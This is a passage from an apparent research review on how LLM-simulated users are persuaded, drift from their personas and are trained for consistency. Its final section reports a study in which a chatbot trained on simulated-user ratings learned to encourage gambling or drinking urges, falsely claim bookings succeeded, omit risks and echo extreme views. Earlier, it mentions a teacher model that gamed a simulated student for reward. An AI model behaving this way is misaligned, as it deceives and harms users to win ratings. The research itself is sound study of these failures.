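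DEBATE measures how far people agree, not whether they agree on the truth. Its topics include factual claims, such as the one about the planets, as well as moral and political ones, so a researcher could compare the two kinds. Excess agreement on moral questions can't be a drift towards accuracy, but it may be a drift towards the model's default view.

### When accurate agreement is a fault

A group of models working on a diagnosis should agree on the right disease, but whether a simulated public should converge on the truth depends on the question under study. Chuang and colleagues argue that truth bias limits the use of simulated groups for studying why people resist the scientific consensus, since the resistance disappears during the simulation. The same bias could distort a test of whether a fact-checking campaign reduces belief in a rumour. If the group corrects itself without the campaign,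 there is little false belief left for the campaign to reduce, and a researcher who ran no control group would credit the campaign with the whole improvement.

Truth bias is a more serious problem when simulated users are used to test persuaders. In experiments by Costello and his colleagues, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. Simulated users with a strong truth bias would probably exaggerate the effect of corrections and understate the effect of falsehoods, so a chatbot that is good at spreading false beliefs could pass a safety test.

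Truth bias may do less harm in training, because an assistant has less to gain from lying to simulated users who notice errors. But real users would miss many of those errors, so the assistant's behavior in training is weak evidence of how it would behave with people who can be fooled.

A simulated group should still learn to the extent that real people do. In the election study by Proma, Pate and colleagues, people who saw others' ratings moved slightly towards the truth, and somewhat further when a chatbot argued for the accurate answer. A faithful group would move by similar amounts on the same statements and leave a similar number of people unconvinced. Some of the topics from 2023, such as whether the sky is blue on a sunny day, offer no such benchmark because hardly anyone disputes the answer. On those topics, any real group would probably also return to the truth quickly.

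On disputed questions, a simulated group's agreement can't be justified as movement towards the truth. If simulated voters discuss a tax and settle on the model's default view, the result reflects that default rather than how real voters would respond. Personas assigned political views can also drift back to the model's default views over a conversation, which would have the same effect.

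## Giving way under repeated pressure

Even without a group, one persuader who keeps pressing can make a simulated user give up its assigned opinion. Real people under the same pressure may hold out, for good reasons or bad ones, and some become more certain of their original opinion. Psychologists have separate terms for these outcomes, and comparisons between models and people are misleading when researchers confuse them.

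### Perseverance, resistance and backfire

Suppose a chatbot tells Dana about a pilot scheme in which most recipients of a basic income kept their jobs, and her stance rises from 30 to 50 out of 100. The next day she learns that the chatbot invented the scheme. If she now answers 45, she shows belief perseverance, because she has kept most of the change after learning that the evidence for it was false. If the argument had instead left her at 30, that would be resistance, and if it had lowered her to 20, that would be a backfire.

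Resistance can be sensible, because many arguments are weak. Perseverance is harder to defend, since Dana keeps a conclusion after its only support has been shown to be false. A researcher who records only that the last message changed nothing cannot tell the two apart. To detect perseverance, the researcher has to know what the target believed before seeing the false evidence, or how that evidence affected similar people who never learned it was false.

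Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran experiments with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones and then heard how well they had done, but the experimenters had assigned the scores at random. *Belief Perseverance*, a summary on the website Changing Minds, gives the scores as 10, 17 and 24 out of 25. The experimenters then told some participants that the scores were fixed in advance and meant nothing. These participants understood and accepted this, yet the false scores still influenced how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do next time.

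In the second experiment, observers who watched each participant receive the score and the explanation also kept their first impressions. Ross and colleagues also tried a fuller debriefing that described perseverance itself, and this generally corrected participants' mistaken views of themselves. A later experiment by the same group found that people persevere in general theories too. Participants read invented case histories suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters, and they still leaned towards whichever theory their cases had suggested after learning that the cases were fictitious.

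Because chance decided who got which score, any difference that remains after the debriefing must come from the discredited feedback. A simple way to measure it is to let $S$ be the average score that people told they had succeeded expect on a new test, and $F$ the average that people told they had failed expect. The share of the false impression that survives is

$$P = \frac{S_{\text{debriefed}} - F_{\text{debriefed}}}{S_{\text{not debriefed}} - F_{\text{not debriefed}}}.$$

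If the averages were 19 and 13 without a debriefing and 17 and 14 after one, $P$ would be (17 − 14)/(19 − 13) = 3/6, so half of the impression would have remained.

In the large persuasion experiments, arguing with people doesn't usually seem to backfire by hardening their views. In the British experiments of 2025, people who initially disagreed with a statement moved further towards it than the average participant. Some individuals may still have moved away, and opinions closely tied to identity may behave differently.

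### Correct answers argued away

Most experiments on models under pressure start from a correct answer. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because…*, collected 1,500 questions that GPT-4 could answer, such as which biblical character a whale swallowed. GPT-4 then wrote arguments for a wrong answer (Noah instead of Jonah). Each conversation began only if the target model got the question right, and lasted up to four messages. The first message asserted the falsehood, and the rest repeated it, offered made-up evidence, claimed expertise or appealed to emotion. After every message, the researchers asked the question again and left this check out of the conversation, so that they would not mistake a polite reply for a changed answer.

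After the bare assertion alone, the five models lost between 4.1% and 63.4% of their correct answers. After four messages, GPT-4 had lost 20.7%, ChatGPT 50.1% and Llama 2 7B 78.2%. Made-up evidence worked best in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and claimed expertise worked best in the other five. Xu and colleagues describe GPT-4 as nearly immune to repetition, although on one question set its losses doubled between the first message and the fourth. Both can be true if its losses after the first message were very small.

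This test inflates the figures because the conversation ends as soon as a model gives a wrong answer and the answer counts as lost, so the total can only rise. A model that gave a wrong answer by chance in 5% of checks would lose $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%, of its answers after four checks without any persuasion. Xu and colleagues set the models to answer with little randomness, which reduces this problem, but a control with four irrelevant messages would show how much of it remains.

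Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, rebuilt the procedure for six later models and added medical questions and judgments about whether a message was hateful. The table shows the share of answers that the models abandoned within four messages.

| Model | General knowledge | Medicine | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 57% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 71% | 39% |
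| Qwen2.5 72B | 39% | 83% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 87% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 91% | 95% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 99% | 95% |

GPT-4o-mini's lead may be partly an artefact, because the researchers kept only questions that the larger GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. The results also weaken the idea that larger models resist pressure better, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen kept more of its answers than the version ten times its size. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that more advanced models were more robust, and *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work that found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade.

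Two of the variations are relevant to simulated users because they resemble lines in a persona. A system prompt about self-esteem, such as one assigning low self-esteem, raised the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini abandoned by 18 to 20 percentage points in all three subjects, but changed Qwen2.5 7B's results by about 4 points at most. Huang and colleagues cite research in which people with moderate self-esteem were easier to persuade than those with low or high self-esteem. A simulated user that gives way because its persona has low self-esteem would be following a stereotype, like the twins in Pohl and colleagues' study that gave way because they were described as agreeable.

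The other variation asked models to state their confidence as the conversation went on. The researchers expected this to help the models hold their positions, but it made them give way sooner. Asking a simulated user after every message how certain it is may therefore change the stance being measured.

Huang and colleagues also trained models on examples of persuasion that had worked on them. GPT-4o-mini then kept 98.6% of its answers, and Mistral went from 35.7% to 79.3%, but the Llama models stayed below 14%. This resistance is useful in an assistant that should not repeat falsehoods, but it could make a simulated user less realistic, since people do change their minds. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, found that models struggle to resist misleading arguments over several turns while still accepting valid corrections.

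### Opinions over longer conversations

Contested opinions are closer to what a simulated user has to defend. In *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), models tried to persuade one another of roughly 960 contested claims and of common misconceptions. The target spoke first and rated its agreement from 1 to 5. The persuader then had four attempts, and the target gave its final decision on the ninth turn. Starting ratings on the contested claims averaged about 3, mostly because models chose 2 or 4, which left room to move in either direction.

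Most persuaders had their largest effect with the first or second attempt. GPT-4o was more than 50% more resistant to misconceptions than Llama 3.3 70B, but on contested claims it was easier to persuade than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3 Haiku was the easiest to persuade on contested claims. Among the newer models in the revised version, o4-mini was both the most persuasive and the hardest to persuade on these claims.

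Bozdag and colleagues also noticed targets that agreed during the conversation and then backed out. On misconceptions, average agreement fell at the final decision, when the prompt reminded the target of the original claim. They suggest that a weak persuader had drifted towards the target's view, so the target was agreeing with a diluted claim. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B gave a rating of complete support to the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in your stomach, but its message praised the claim only as a humorous exaggeration for teaching children. When Llama 3.3 70B had to choose its final stance from written options, the choice matched its rating in only 69% of the conversations about misconceptions, compared with 98% for GPT-4o-mini.

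The starting ratings also call for caution. When the researchers asked for them five more times outside the conversation, the new average differed from the original by 0.3 to 0.5 steps for most models and by 1.1 steps for Llama 3.1 8B. A one-step belief update by that model could easily be noise.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, ran ten rounds of conversation about moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. They chose questions on which models often disagree. In the debates, two models argued opposite sides, and the researchers compared each model's answers before and after.

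| Model | Switched its answer | Average change in agreement (0 to 100) | Switched its choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 29.2 | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 18.0 | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 19.1 | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4% | 13.4 | 17.8% |

GPT-5 switched 72.7% of its answers when only one side tried to persuade it, using information. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated beliefs early, but the actions they chose kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A short test could therefore measure the full change in stated beliefs but miss much of the change in behaviour.

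The middle column counts movement away from the model's opening view as positive and movement further into it as negative:

$$d = s\,(y_{\text{post}} - y_{\text{init}}), \qquad s = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } y_{\text{init}} < 50 \\ -1 & \text{if } y_{\text{init}} > 50. \end{cases}$$

A stance that rises from 20 to 45 scores +25, and one that hardens from 80 to 90 scores −10. Their average, +7.5, looks like mild persuasion even though one of the two conversations backfired. The measure is also biased. A model that begins at 95 has far more room to move down than up, so even random answers would produce a positive score.

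Models also shifted when nobody was trying to persuade them. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to survey questions. Removing the sentences most relevant to each question did not consistently reduce such shifts, which suggests that the general slant of the text caused much of the change. Geng and colleagues measured all these shifts immediately afterwards and did not test how long they last.

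*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) assigns each target a stance instead of using its own. Groups of 18 to 42 simulated social media users, played by GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or one of two Gemini 2.5 models, wrote and read posts about 55 policy statements for ten rounds. Each target's stance began between 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on its distance from the persuader in the network, and its persona text changed with its stance. The study included 4,400 runs.

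With a single persuader, 69% to 83% of targets in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.10 towards the persuader's side, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest network. But targets who saw more of the persuader's posts in a round did not reliably move further in the next, so the posts probably don't explain the whole change. When two persuaders competed, average stances finished near the model's default view of the topic. Brockers and colleagues measured the same pull towards the default in pairs. With two persuaders, 58% of GPT-4o's targets started near neutral and swung back and forth, about three times the share with one.

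Only 0.18% of the targets' messages explicitly reversed a position, so a researcher who read the posts would have missed most of the changes in stance. The persona text changed along with the stance, so a target whose stance had shifted had less of its original character to return to, whereas a real person usually remembers what she used to think.

### Comparing like with like

For some models, the gap between how easily models and people give way is much smaller when the same kinds of change are compared. A model that abandons a fact after four messages looks far weaker when it is compared with a person who keeps a political opinion for life.

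| Kind of change | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost to arguments for a wrong one | About 22% | 21% (GPT-4) to 78% (Llama 2 7B) |
| Moved to the other side of an issue | 48% | 24% (gpt-oss-120b) to 55% (GPT-5) |
| Points moved by targets on a 100-point scale | 15.2 | 13.4 (gpt-oss-120b) to 29.2 (GPT-5) |

The first human figure comes from the quiz in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for wrong answers and people's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 55.1%. The second is the share of opponents in the 2026 British experiments who supported the policy after talking to a model. The third is for people who initially disagreed in the 2025 British experiments. The model figures come from Xu and colleagues and from Geng and colleagues' debates.

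These rows are only roughly comparable. The quiz result and the 15.2-point figure are measured against a control group, but the model figures are not. The quiz questions were also harder than Xu's, and people who are unsure of an answer have more reason to listen. Still, GPT-4's losses in 2023 were close to people's, so a flip rate alone can't show that a model is unusually easy to sway.

In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), the two most easily persuaded models, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, changed almost half of their decisions in ambiguous moral cases, while persuasion largely failed in clear ones. The stakes also differ, because human quiz takers lost money when they gave in and a model loses nothing.

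Identity is harder to simulate. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) distinguishes how certain a belief is from how central it is, meaning how much other beliefs depend on it. A person who stopped believing the Earth is round would also have to rethink time zones and navigation. DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 resisted at first, then declared that "The Earth is flat" after the user made the dispute a matter of personal trust. A researcher would have to ask it about time zones next to find out whether it had changed a belief or only produced a sentence.

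Memory works differently too, since Dana forgets most of the arguments but remembers where she stood and whom she has argued with about it.

Finally, most of these models were defending their own answers, so their capitulation rates don't establish how often a model will give way when it simulates a user with someone else's belief. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), for example, the prompt gives the target a person's belief as a number out of 100 and tells it to match that person's perspective "even if it is not factual".

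None of the five multi-turn studies of models put people through the same conversations. Any people involved only checked the messages or the labels. DEBATE's short chats and Griffin and colleagues' repeated statements offer a matched comparison between models and people, but with less pressure.

None of these studies tried the discredited-evidence design on simulated users either, although it would be easy to run. Each simulated user would take the suicide-note test, receive a random score, and in half of the runs learn that the score was random. The researcher would then compute $P$ for both models and people. It is hard to predict how the model would respond. It might discount the score completely, because the debriefing explicitly instructs it to, or a high score might keep raising its answers as long as it remains in the prompt. Running the test with and without the score still in the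 prompt would distinguish these possibilities.

### Five rounds of insistence

Suppose a chatbot tells Dana five times, without giving a reason, that everyone should receive a basic income, and then presents evidence from a pilot scheme. The table gives invented stances out of 100 for the real Dana, a simulated Dana that gives in, and a simulated Dana that is too rigid.

| Message | Dana | Capitulating model | Over-rigid model |
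|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1st assertion | 30 | 42 | 30 |
| 2nd assertion | 32 | 53 | 30 |
| 3rd assertion | 31 | 62 | 30 |
| 4th assertion | 30 | 69 | 30 |
| 5th assertion | 27 | 74 | 30 |
| Evidence from the pilot scheme | 36 | 79 | 30 |

Dana warms slightly to a claim she keeps hearing, then gets annoyed, and by the fifth round she believes it a little less than she did at the start. This pattern is a guess, because Moore and colleagues never tested their repeating persuader on people. The model that gives way responds to each repetition as if it were new evidence.

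Over the five assertions, the capitulating model is on average 30 points away from Dana, and the over-rigid model is only 1.2 points away. The sixth message gives a good reason, and Dana moves 9 points. The rigid model doesn't move at all, and the capitulating model moves 5 points, exactly as far as it did for the previous bare assertion, so neither model has responded to the evidence. A researcher who tested only the five assertions would choose the rigid model as nearly perfect.

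If the chatbot then admitted that it had misreported the pilot scheme, Dana might settle at 33, keeping two thirds of her last change. The rigid model would have no change to reverse. The capitulating model would probably accept the admission as readily as it had accepted everything else, and could return to 74 at once. It would therefore look more rational than Dana if they were judged only by how well they discard discredited evidence, even though its opinions are the weakest.

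## Personas that lose their character during a conversation

A simulated user can lose its assigned character or opinion during a conversation, whether or not anyone argues against it. This loss is called persona drift, while persuasion is a change that the persuader's messages cause. Researchers can easily mistake one for the other, because a persona that has lost its opinion may report the same stance as one that has changed its mind.

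A persona is usually a few sentences at the start of the prompt, and every new message makes it a smaller part of what the model reads. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models give these opening instructions less weight as a conversation grows. It adds that preference training may pull models away from characters who behave in socially unexpected ways. The simulated user then often expresses the model's default view, so on settled factual questions drift can look like truth bias.

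### Subtracting the drift

Suppose a simulated user starts at 20 out of 100 on a basic income and ends at 45 after a conversation with a persuader. The researcher then starts the same user at 20 again and has it make small talk for the same number of turns. It ends at 38. The change in the first conversation splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{45-20}_{\text{total: }25} = \underbrace{38-20}_{\text{drift: }18} + \underbrace{45-38}_{\text{persuader: }7}.$$

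Drift accounts for 18 of the 25 points and the persuader for at most 7, assuming that the persona drifts at least as much in an argument as in small talk. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study in which instructions to debate made personas less stable, which gives this assumption some support. But an argument about a basic income might keep reminding the model of the persona's opinion. Drift would then account for fewer than 18 points and the persuader for more than 7.

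The correction can change whether a simulated user seems too easy or too hard to persuade. In the British experiments of 2025, initial opponents moved 15.2 points. By comparison, a simulated user that moves 25 points seems too easy to persuade, and one that moves 7 seems too hard. The human figure is measured against a control group, so the simulated figure should be too.

A researcher therefore needs a control conversation, and its subject matters. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models stayed close to their usual assistant character when discussing code or writing, but moved much further from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI. Those models had no assigned persona, but the result suggests that a chat about the weather may be a poor control for a heated argument. A closer match would be an equally long conversation about a basic income in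 which the partner asks questions and takes no side. The researcher also needs to run both conversations many times, because a 7-point gap between two single runs could be noise.

### Partisans who moved towards the model's view

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) showed early on that assigned political identities wear off. They had a model write background stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including their positions on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third kind of participant was told only "You are an American", to show the model's own leanings.

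One participant of each kind took turns in a debate. Each rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10 before the debate and after every round. The researchers left these ratings out of the conversation and ran each debate 40 times with different background stories. The main results come from GPT-3.5. Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B behaved similarly.

The participant without a party kept a steady position, and the partisans moved towards it. On every topic except illegal immigration, that position was closer to the Democrats', so the Republicans moved the most. On immigration, both sides moved towards the middle. Most of the change came in the first round.

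This could still be persuasion, since the Republican faced two opponents. But when Taubenfeld and colleagues removed the participant without a party, the partisans still moved towards the model's view. Pairs of Republicans also became more moderate. They had no opponent to persuade them, and merely averaging each other's ratings would have left the mean over 40 debates roughly where it began. Pairs of Democrats also drifted towards the model's view. Like-minded people may instead become more polarised, as groups of Labour or Conservative supporters did after discussing government policy in an English experiment that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite.

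To test whether the model's leanings caused the drift, the researchers changed those leanings. They asked a simulated partisan 100 general questions about politics, collected 20 answers to each, and trained Mistral 7B on the answers. Then they reran the debates with the original background stories. After training on Republican answers, all three participants rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on Democratic answers pushed ratings the other way or left them almost unchanged.

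The size of the shift depended on how much of the model the training could alter. Before training, the participant without a party ended the debate on racism at 8.4. After training on Republican answers, it ended between 5.1 and 1.9. The strongest version's score on the MMLU knowledge test also fell, from 59.0% to 48.6%. A different method, which taught the model to prefer Republican answers to Democratic ones, lowered the rating to 0.4 and the MMLU score by only two points.

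Since the background stories stayed the same, the model's altered leanings must have caused the change. But the training may also have shifted the ratings that participants gave before the debate, so the experiment is better evidence that a model's leanings affect its personas than a measure of how far those personas drift. The participants also rated themselves. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a follow-up, warns that self-ratings can amplify a model's own bias and recommends a separate judge model.

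### Drift when nobody is arguing

Later studies used a neutral partner. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, play people with different degrees of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The simulated people described a working day over 18 turns to a partner instructed to ask simple questions and avoid influencing them. At three points, they filled in a clinical questionnaire about their symptoms, and three judge models rated these from the transcript alone.

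For the personas with strong symptoms, the self-reported score hardly changed, from 28.2 to 28.4 out of 36, but the judges' rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The drop in the judges' rating was 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and only 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated people still described themselves as the prompt did, but their messages showed fewer of the symptoms.

Persuasion studies mostly ask simulated users to report their own stance, so they could miss this kind of drift. A user might still report 20 out of 100 but write messages that sound undecided, so the persuader would be talking to someone milder than the persona describes. But stable self-reports of symptoms don't guarantee stable self-reports of opinions. Taubenfeld's partisans changed their own ratings, and so did the simulated people whom Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues questioned repeatedly without any discussion.

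Leins and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Gonnermann-Müller's, tested four newer models in 28-turn conversations: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each played a student with moderate or strong ADHD telling a neutral friend about school. The same four models, without seeing the persona, scored the symptoms in each four-turn segment on a scale from 0 to 54. The researchers also tried to stop the drift by inserting instructions that the friend couldn't see, some on a fixed schedule and others only when the score had moved away from its first value.

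| Instruction inserted | First score | Last score | Slowing of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after a change in score | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona again, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona again, after a change in score | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Correction of the particular behaviours that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

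Without help, the personas lost almost three quarters of their symptoms. The percentages cover only the period after turn 8, when the instructions could begin to work, which is why even the best method ended well below its first score. Some of the decline may be harmless, since a student who has finished describing a chaotic lesson has fewer occasions to seem distracted. No real students had the same conversation for comparison. But there is little sign that newer models have solved the problem.

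*SPASM* (2026), a method for generating long conversations between personas, measures drift through changes in meaning. Its researchers ask each persona about its concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation and again at intervals. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), then compute

$$\text{Drift}_t = d_{\cos}\big(\text{emb}(r_t),\, \text{emb}(r_0)\big),$$

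where $r_0$ is the answer before the conversation, $r_t$ the answer at turn $t$, and $d_{\cos}$ the cosine distance, which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. A user who had heard an excellent argument and one who had lost the persona could get the same score, so this measure also needs a control conversation.

The published designs cover different parts of the comparison.

| Study | Condition with influence | Condition without influence |
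|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues, 2023 | Pairs exchange tweets | Each simulated person repeats its opinion alone |
| Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues | Group discussion | 20 rounds of questions, no discussion |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Debate between parties | None, though like-minded pairs come close |
| Brockers and colleagues | Debate in pairs | None; a statistical model estimates the drift |
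| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | None | 18 turns with a neutral partner |
| Leins and colleagues | None | 28 turns with a neutral friend |

Chuang's and Djurdjevac Conrad's designs let researchers subtract drift. But simulated people who only repeat their opinions read much less new text than they would in a conversation, so these controls may understate drift. A stronger design would have the same personas talk with a neutral friend and, separately, with a persuader.

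### Training a persona to stay consistent

According to *CustomerSim* (2026), most reinforcement learning for consistent personas concerns fictional characters in games. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to simulated users: a chat partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient in therapy. They scored consistency with a judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, which answers 1 if two texts are compatible and 0 if they aren't. If $P$ is the persona and $r_1, \dots, r_T$ are the user's messages, two of their scores are

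$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t), \qquad C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t).$$

$C_{\text{prompt}}$ is the share of messages that fit the persona, and $C_{\text{line}}$ is the share that do not contradict any earlier message. For another score, the judge answers questions about the user based on the conversation and compares these answers with the ones the persona implies.

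$C_{\text{line}}$ can miss drift. In longer conversations with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each model's messages fitted its persona less well but agreed more with one another. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that once a character has drifted, its new messages are consistent with its earlier drifted ones.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with $C_{\text{prompt}}$ as the reward, and compared it with the same model trained only to imitate the generated conversations.

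| Role | Original model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

The paper's abstract reports that inconsistency fell by more than 55%, but that figure seems to describe the 58.5% rise in the chat partner's consistency score. Based on the scores in the table, the share of inconsistent messages fell by 72% for the patient and by about 95% for the other two. The gains lasted in conversations of 60 messages, where the trained patient scored 0.88 for consistency and the original scored 0.57.

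These figures come from the same judge that supplied the reward, and the test reused existing personas. Human ratings also supported the finding of an improvement, but the raters often disagreed about what counts as consistent. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem alone. When simulating patients, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.64 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.46. The researchers didn't train a larger model, so it is unknown how much current commercial models would improve.

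### A change of mind or a lapse

Consistency training can also remove a simulated user's ability to change its mind. Suppose Dana's persona doubts a basic income, and she sends ten messages. After hearing about the pilot scheme, she supports the policy from her sixth message onwards. Five of the ten messages fit her persona, so $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.5. Of the nine messages that count towards $C_{\text{line}}$, five contradict something she said earlier, so $C_{\text{line}}$ is 4/9, or 0.44. If she ignored the evidence, she would score 1 on both, so a model trained on either score would learn to ignore evidence.

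In one sample conversation from Abdulhai and colleagues, Henry is a construction manager who hides his feelings and thinks talking about them wastes time. After several patient questions from a therapist, he admits he is afraid people will find out he isn't as put together as he pretends. The judge marked this as inconsistent with his persona, although getting a guarded person to open up is much of the point of therapy. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of tone or perspective.

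They still wanted consistency because, in earlier work, a simulated student was easily talked into preferring whichever way of learning was easier to teach, so the teacher model earned rewards without teaching better. Training the student to keep its preference closes this loophole, but does so by making the student harder to persuade in general.

The inserted instructions that Leins and colleagues tested have the same problem. Their best method compares the persona's current behaviour with its behaviour at the start and corrects any large difference. If applied to opinions, it would undo changes caused by good arguments as readily as changes caused by drift.

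Consistency and responsiveness may be compatible. After Brockers and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral, its simulated speakers held their assigned views better and also tended to respond more strongly to their partners. This was only a trend, in one model and on one topic. It suggests that when a model's default opinion matches its persona's, the persona drifts less toward the default, so more of any change in its opinion comes from the conversation.

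A training method that separates the two cases must account for what the user heard. The simplest fix is to show the judge the whole conversation and ask whether the person could plausibly have changed their mind by then. Henry would probably pass this test. But Chen and colleagues found that models agree with one another more than with people about which arguments are convincing, so the judge would reward changes of mind that follow arguments convincing to models.

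A more direct test is to rerun the conversation with filler in place of the persuader's reasons, as Qian did. If the persona still changes its opinion, the original change was probably a lapse in character. If it doesn't, the reasons caused the original change, though a real person might not have found them convincing.

Human data can address that last doubt. Let $d_N$ and $d_P$ be a simulated user's belief updates after a neutral and a persuasive conversation, and $h_N$ and $h_P$ the average updates of similar people. Training could minimise

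$$|d_N - h_N| + |d_P - h_P|.$$

If people move 1 point after the neutral conversation and 10 after the persuasive one, the drifting simulated user that moved 18 and 25 has an error of 17 + 15 = 32. A simulated user that never moves has an error of 11, so training would favour it over the drifting one. But one that moves 2 and 12 has an error of 3. This measure compares averages, so a real version would also have to preserve the differences between people.

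Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, avoid the problem of training by keeping the opinion outside the language model. A simulated person's opinion is a probability $b$. One model writes messages that express it, and another reads each incoming message and scores its support for the policy as $e$, from 0 to 1. Ordinary arithmetic then updates the opinion:

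$$b' = b + \eta\,(e-b) + \rho\,(b_0-b).$$

The $\eta$ term moves the opinion towards what the person has just heard, and the $\rho$ term pulls it back towards its starting value, $b_0$. A stubbornness setting makes $\eta$ smaller, so the researcher decides how readily each person changes.

Akbar and colleagues could perfectly recover the order of the stubbornness settings from conversations simulated with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Scout, but they did not compare these with human conversations. Biases returned when the models read and wrote messages. Groups of very pliable simulated people whose opinions initially averaged 0.50 ended at an average of 0.50 with GPT-5.4, but 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout.

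Small talk could cause drift even in this system, because every message counts as one unit of evidence, whatever it contains. Suppose someone starts at 0.20 with a stubbornness of 4 (the recovery tests covered values from 0.5 to 32), and the reading model scores a remark about the weather as balanced, at 0.5. The opinion rises to 0.26 after one such remark and settles at about 0.34 after many. Giving no weight to messages without an argument would prevent this, but a model would still have to decide what counts as an argument.

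## Simulated users written to be gullible or vulnerable

In most of the studies so far, a simulated user that was too easily persuaded was a fault, but some researchers build in this weakness on purpose. They tell a model to play someone who follows a chatbot's advice without question, or who wants an excuse to drink, and then observe whether an assistant discovers the weakness and exploits it. They assume the user is susceptible and measure how the assistant behaves.

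A simulated user written to be gameable only has to respond like some people, not like the average person. The value of the experiment therefore depends on how many such people exist and how closely the simulated user resembles them.

### Four settings with a built-in weakness

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on rewards derived from a simulated user's ratings. They built four settings in which harmful behaviour could earn a good rating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these settings, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice.

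| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What earns a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | An urge to gamble, steal, drink or similar | Approval of the urge | To encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, table or event | No mention of an error | To claim success, avoid the subject or discourage the trip |
| Advice | Doubt about a risky step, such as trying cigarettes | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the risks |
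| Politics | A question that reveals a political leaning | Agreement with that leaning | To agree, however extreme the view |

In the therapy setting, the researchers distinguished gameable users from non-gameable ones in the rating model's prompt and in the user's background. The prompt stated what the user wanted. A gameable overspender "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", while a non-gameable one wanted the chatbot to advise against it. In the background, which the chatbot could read as notes from earlier sessions, Claude gave gameable users traits implying that the therapist could easily convince them, and gave the others traits implying that they made their own decisions.

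The simulated patient in this setting sends one message, receives one reply and rates it. Its prompt fixes what it wants in advance, and it has no stance for the chatbot to change. In the terms used for Dana, only the rating responds to the chatbot. The experiment therefore tests whether a chatbot learns to tell people what they already want to hear, which is a narrower skill than persuading them.

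The advice setting comes closer to persuasion. A model estimated from the conversation how likely the user was to take the risky step, and the simulation used that estimate to decide at random whether they did. Users who took the step had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, as is a booking tool that always fails. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations and make no claim about how often it would.

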